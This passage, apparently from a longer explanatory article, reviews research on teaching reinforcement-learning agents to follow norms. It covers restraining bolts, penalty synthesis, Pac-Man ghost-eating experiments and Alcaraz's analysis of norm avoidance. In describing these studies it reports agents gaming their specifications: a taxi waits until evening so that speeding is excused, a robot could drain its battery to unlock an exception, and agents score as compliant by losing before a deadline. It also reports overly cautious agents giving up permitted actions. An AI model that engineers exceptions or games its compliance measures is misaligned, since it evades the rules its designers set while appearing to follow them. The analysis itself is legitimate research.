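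When an exception applies, the agent gets back the points it lost for the violation. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it was carrying none at the time. It took wood once and then stopped. The team found all these penalties by trial and error.

### Why rewarding compliance backfires

Neufeld and colleagues use a small example to show why they replaced rewards with penalties. A merchant starts in a dangerous area. It earns 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it brings to market, and the discount factor is 0.9. A norm forbids taking wood, and the merchant gets a reward $r$ for every step in which it doesn't break this norm. The table gives the discounted totals for three policies.

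| What the merchant does | Points from the game | Reward for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Brings only ore to market | 75.4 | $6.51r$ |
| Brings ore and wood to market | 143.0 | $5.86r$ |
| Stays in danger until the bandits defeat it | −10.3 | $7.94r$ |

The merchant prefers the first policy to the second only if $r$ is above 103.1, and prefers it to the third only if $r$ is below 60.0. No reward meets both conditions. If the merchant instead loses $r$ points for taking wood, any penalty above 103.1 makes it prefer the first policy to both others, because staying in danger no longer earns anything.

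The example is less conclusive than it looks, because the calculation deducts only one step's reward when the merchant takes wood. Under the original bolt's definition, "never take wood" stays false after the first breach, so the merchant would also lose the reward for every later step. Any $r$ between about 22 and 60 would then make the first policy the best of the three. Rewarding compliance can therefore work here, but the designer has to find the right range, and too large a reward makes the merchant stay where it is. Neufeld and colleagues report this problem in their experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles to collect more reward.

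### One objective for each norm

A single total mixes the agent's earnings with its penalties for every norm. In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues separate them. The agent keeps one estimate for its ordinary reward and one for each norm, and the objective for a norm is simply −1 for every breach. The value of a policy $\pi$ for norm $i$ is then

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,v_i(t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

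where $v_i(t)$ is 1 if the agent breaks norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. They call a policy *maximally compliant* if it has the highest possible value for every norm in every state. Their first theorem is that such a policy minimises the discounted count of violations of each norm. The formula makes this easy to see, since maximising a negative count is the same as minimising the count.

Discounting favours late violations, as it did with the deletion cost. With $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that breaks a norm twice, at steps 10 and 11, has a discounted count of $0.35+0.31=0.66$. It ranks above a policy that breaks the norm once, at step 1, which has a count of 0.9. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations whenever episodes have a fixed limit, so that distant but unavoidable violations keep their full weight.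 This would suit the robot, whose errand lasts six steps.

A maximally compliant policy exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms at once. The robot's map doesn't meet this condition. At the last moment when the robot can still deliver on time, the only optimal action for N1 (keep out of the zone) is to wait, and the only optimal action for N3 (deliver) is to enter. If a second corridor is open, taking it is optimal for both norms.

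When norms conflict, Neufeld and colleagues ask the designer to rank them by priority. They then compare the policies' discounted counts lexicographically, and prove that at least one policy is always best in this order.

### From priorities to penalties

The designer supplies only the order, and an algorithm finds penalties that enforce it:

1. It computes the policies that would be best under at least one choice of penalties. Together these form the *convex hull*.
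2. It picks the policy $\pi^*$ that comes first in the priority order.
3. It solves a linear program for the smallest total of penalties $r_1+\dots+r_N$ that makes $\pi^*$ better than every other policy $\pi$ by some margin $\epsilon$:

$$V_R^{\pi^*}-\sum_i r_i\,n_i^{\pi^*}\;\ge\;V_R^{\pi}-\sum_i r_i\,n_i^{\pi}+\epsilon$$

Here $V_R$ is the expected ordinary reward and $n_i$ the discounted count of violations of norm $i$.

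We can work out the last step by hand for the robot if the five traces are its only options, it has no other reward, and we ignore discounting. Suppose the order is N3, then N1, then N2 (sound the horn in the zone), which makes T2 the best trace, and the margin is 1.

- T4 has two more steps in the zone than T2, so $2r_1\ge1$.
- T3 differs from T2 only in the silent horn, so $r_2\ge1$.
- In T1 the robot breaks N3 instead of N1, so $r_3\ge r_1+1$.

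T5 adds no further restriction. The smallest penalties are 0.5 for N1, 1 for N2 and 1.5 for N3.

N2 is the least important norm, yet its penalty is twice as large as N1's. The penalties make T2 best, but they give T1, T3 and T4 the same total of 1.5, even though the priority order ranks T3 above T4 and T4 above T1. Penalties from this method can therefore train a robot to produce T2, but they don't measure how bad the other traces are.

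The same thing happened in the merchant experiments. The most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to stay out of danger. When only the danger norm applied, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. When both applied, it crossed one dangerous area to reach the market but avoided another on a more profitable route. The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for danger, so their sizes don't reflect how serious each violation is. The more important norm probably needs a smaller penalty because the merchant also earns money by reaching the market.

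Keeping the norms separate also makes them easier to change. Neufeld and colleagues added a permission that let the merchant take wood only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree and took wood from the second, once the permission was in force. Switching a norm on or off may require solving the linear program again, but not recomputing the convex hull.

Computing the convex hull takes the most time and memory. In the worst case, the hull's size grows exponentially with the number of states, and each automaton multiplies the number of states. For the two conflicting norms on the merchant's small map, the computation took about two and a half hours and needed up to 256 GB of memory.

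Alcaraz doesn't use penalties, so that no reward can make up for a violation. His agent estimates future violations and future reward separately. It keeps only the actions with the lowest estimated violations, then takes the one with the highest estimated reward. This method doesn't need a convex hull, but it brings back the garage problem.

Alcaraz softens this by letting the designer set a tolerance. With a tolerance of one violation, a simulated taxi took a short cut over a forbidden strip of pavement. But the agent applies the tolerance to each choice separately, not to the total, so a taxi that has just committed one tolerated violation may commit another at the next step.

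### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Tables of estimates are practical only for small worlds. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues combined the normative restraining bolt with neural networks, which can estimate values for states the agent has never visited. They used two standard algorithms, deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly.

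The agent plays Pac-Man in a maze of 5 by 18 cells with two ghosts. It gets 10 points for each of 55 food pellets and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses one point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. After eating a power pellet, it can eat ghosts for a while, at 200 points each. The six sets of norms use these four rules:

- **Ban:** never eat a ghost.
- **Blue exception:** eating the blue ghost is allowed.
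- **Deadline:** eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- **Lost turn:** after eating a ghost, stop for one turn.

The lost turn is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The ban conflicts directly with the deadline, and the deadline takes priority. For each set of norms and each algorithm, the team trained 20 policies and tested each on 10,000 games. The table shows the average breaches per game for agents given a list of game features as input.

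| Norms | Algorithm | Deadline breaches | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Ban | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Ban | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Ban, blue exception | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Ban, blue exception | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Deadline | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
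| Deadline | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Ban, deadline | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Ban, deadline | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Ban, blue exception, deadline | DQN | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Ban, blue exception, deadline | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Ban, deadline, lost turn | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| Ban, deadline, lost turn | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

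(The rows without norms show how often an untrained-for rule would have been broken, counting every ghost as forbidden.)

With the ban alone, the DQN agents went from eating 3.7 ghosts per game to eating fewer than one in a hundred games. Their average score fell from 1,490 to 869, a drop of about 620 points. Eating 3.7 ghosts is worth about 740 points, but the agents made up part of that loss by winning more often.

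A low violation count can also come from too much caution, so it doesn't by itself show that an agent learned better. With the blue exception, PPO agents ate fewer forbidden ghosts than DQN agents, but they also ate only 0.7 permitted blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.8 when they had no norms. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble telling the two ghosts apart with the features it received.

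When the ban and the deadline conflicted, PPO agents did roughly what the designers wanted. They missed the deadline in about 4% of games, ate about one ghost per game, and ate more than one in only 5.6% of games. DQN agents missed the deadline in about 41% of games and won 18%.

Even that 41% makes the agents look better than they were. They ate a ghost in at most 9% of games, so in at least half of all games they neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline. This is possible only if their score never reached 100 in those games. The violation specification becomes true when the deadline arrives, so a game that the agent loses before then counts as having no violations.

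The DQN results for conflicting norms may also reflect training as much as the norms themselves. Adding the lost turn, a duty to pause after eating a ghost, cut deadline breaches from 41% to 12%, although it gives the agent no obvious reason to eat one sooner. When the team tried different penalties for the norm set with the blue exception and the deadline, DQN broke both norms less often, at 0.08 and 0.05 breaches per game, and its score fell only slightly, to 1,182.

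### Searching for penalties

Computing exact penalties, as in the merchant's case, was not feasible for Pac-Man because the convex hull would need too much memory, so Neufeld and colleagues searched for good penalties instead. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of values between 50 and 5,000, trained five policies with each combination, and tested every policy on 1,000 games. They chose the combination that scored best on their formula for relaxed priorities, with the parameter $b$ set to 10. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search with 500 training runs of that length takes about 2,500 hours of computing.

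The trade-off from raising $b$, described earlier, appeared in the set with the blue exception and the deadline. As the agents broke the ban more often and missed slightly fewer deadlines, their score also rose, because forbidden ghosts are worth as many points as permitted ones. A designer who looked only at the top norm and the score would miss the damage to the lower norm.

As a check, the team ran the same kind of search on the merchant. The search found different penalties from the exact method, but they led to the same behaviour. This is reassuring about the search and is another reason not to treat the size of a penalty as meaningful.

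Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game. Under the ban, these agents ate a forbidden ghost less than once in a thousand games. With the deadline alone, they missed it in about 14% of games and won 65%. Training produced no policies worth reporting for the three sets of norms that combine the ban with the deadline. The penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the choices that caused it, so the agent has difficulty learning the connection, especially when another norm penalises the remedy.

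Under the ban, two other methods for deep reinforcement learning have published averages of 0.06 and 0.19 breaches per game, compared with 0.005 and 0.009 for the restraining bolts. With the blue exception, the results are much closer, at 0.03 and 0.05 for the other methods and 0.02 and 0.05 for the bolts. The bolts had more training steps, but the other methods need a model of the game for planning and can handle only maintenance obligations.

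### Waiting for an exception

An agent can also lower its violation count by bringing about an exception to the norm. Alcaraz noticed this in a simulated taxi that must not speed unless it is running late. The program treats the taxi as late when it has a passenger in the evening. In one version of the simulation, the taxi was not penalised for time that passed before it picked up a passenger. It learned to wait until evening, collect its passenger and then drive fast, which earned it the highest possible reward with no violations.

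He calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed outside. Suppose the delivery robot may enter the banned zone when its battery is low, because the nearest charger is inside. It could then drive in circles at the depot until its battery runs down, and cross the zone without a recorded violation. The robot has a reason to create exceptions, whereas the fallacy of the prohibited exception, discussed earlier, gave an agent a reason to prevent harmless ones.

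In Alcaraz's remedy, the agent learns to predict three things separately for each norm: whether it will act against the norm, whether an exception will suspend the norm, and whether it will commit a violation, which means acting against a norm that no exception suspends. The agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely.

He then defines three orders of priority for choosing actions:

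- **Lex** minimises violations first, then actions against norms that the agent itself caused to be suspended, and finally maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two steps before reward. The agent tries to reach its goals, and then to comply even with norms that somebody else caused to be suspended.
- **Lex-O** is like Lex-C, but excuses the agent if it triggered the exception while legitimately pursuing another goal.

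Alcaraz compared these with an agent that only maximises reward, using six small deterministic cases.

| Case | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement because the road is blocked, and there is no detour | right | right | right | right |
| The same, but there is a detour | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| An energy manager uses too little shared power so that it may buy more | wrong | right | right | right |
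| The same, but using less also helps the neighbours | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| A tram waits for extra passengers so that it may speed | wrong | right | right | right |
| The same, but serving a busy stop is also a goal | wrong | right | right | right |

Lex-O gets all six cases right, but Alcaraz judges them by the same definition of norm avoidance that he used to design the methods. The results confirm that the methods do what he intended in very simple settings. They don't test whether other people would agree with his verdicts, and he accepts that some may not. In the fourth case, he thinks the energy manager should help its neighbours and then buy power. Someone who finds this suspicious should prefer Lex-C, which would have the manager help the neighbours but not buy power afterwards.

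The remedy can also fail where norms conflict. Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O all minimise violations before anything else. If the robot stays at the depot, it violates N3, and if it crosses with a full battery, it violates N1. If it has time to run down its battery first, it can deliver without violating either norm, so all three methods would choose to do that. This protects the zone no better than crossing with a full battery, and the medicine arrives later. One could fix this by counting it as a full violation when an agent acts against a norm that it suspended itself. The two crossings would then tie on violations, and the agent could choose the faster one.

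Another limitation of Alcaraz's basic version is that it records the worst step on a path for each norm instead of adding up the breaches, so T2 and T4 tie again. He suggests using a sum where repeated or lasting violations matter.

### Labels and unwritten rules

All these agents learned in games or grid worlds, where the program has exact information about what is happening. Even the agents that played Pac-Man from images got their penalties from labels that the game supplied. A hospital robot would have to work out from its sensors whether it is in the zone. Neufeld and colleagues warn that wrong labels would cause undeserved and missed penalties, which can slow learning and produce worse policies.

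Even a small error rate can produce more false breaches than real ones. Suppose the robot takes 1,000 steps a day outside the zone and its detector wrongly reports the zone in 1% of them. That adds about ten false breaches a day, compared with perhaps one real breach. The robot might learn to avoid a harmless corridor where the detector often reports the zone by mistake, or to cross the zone where the detector misses it.

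People also wrote every norm in these experiments by hand. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to discover the norms itself. It enters a simulated café, shop or similar place where everyone else follows a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as queuing in a zigzag or using only certain doors. A red cross appears over anyone who breaks the rule. The agent has 200 steps to work out the rule, then must complete new tasks without breaking it.

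The best language model completed its task without any violation in 55.3% of NormGym's test episodes. The models sometimes changed their behaviour after receiving a red cross themselves, but learned little from watching others follow or break the rule. NormGym is a grid world where sanctions are immediate, public and always correct, so a real workplace could well be harder. Its main measure is also all or nothing, so an agent that completes its task with one violation gets the same failing result as one that ignores the rule throughout.
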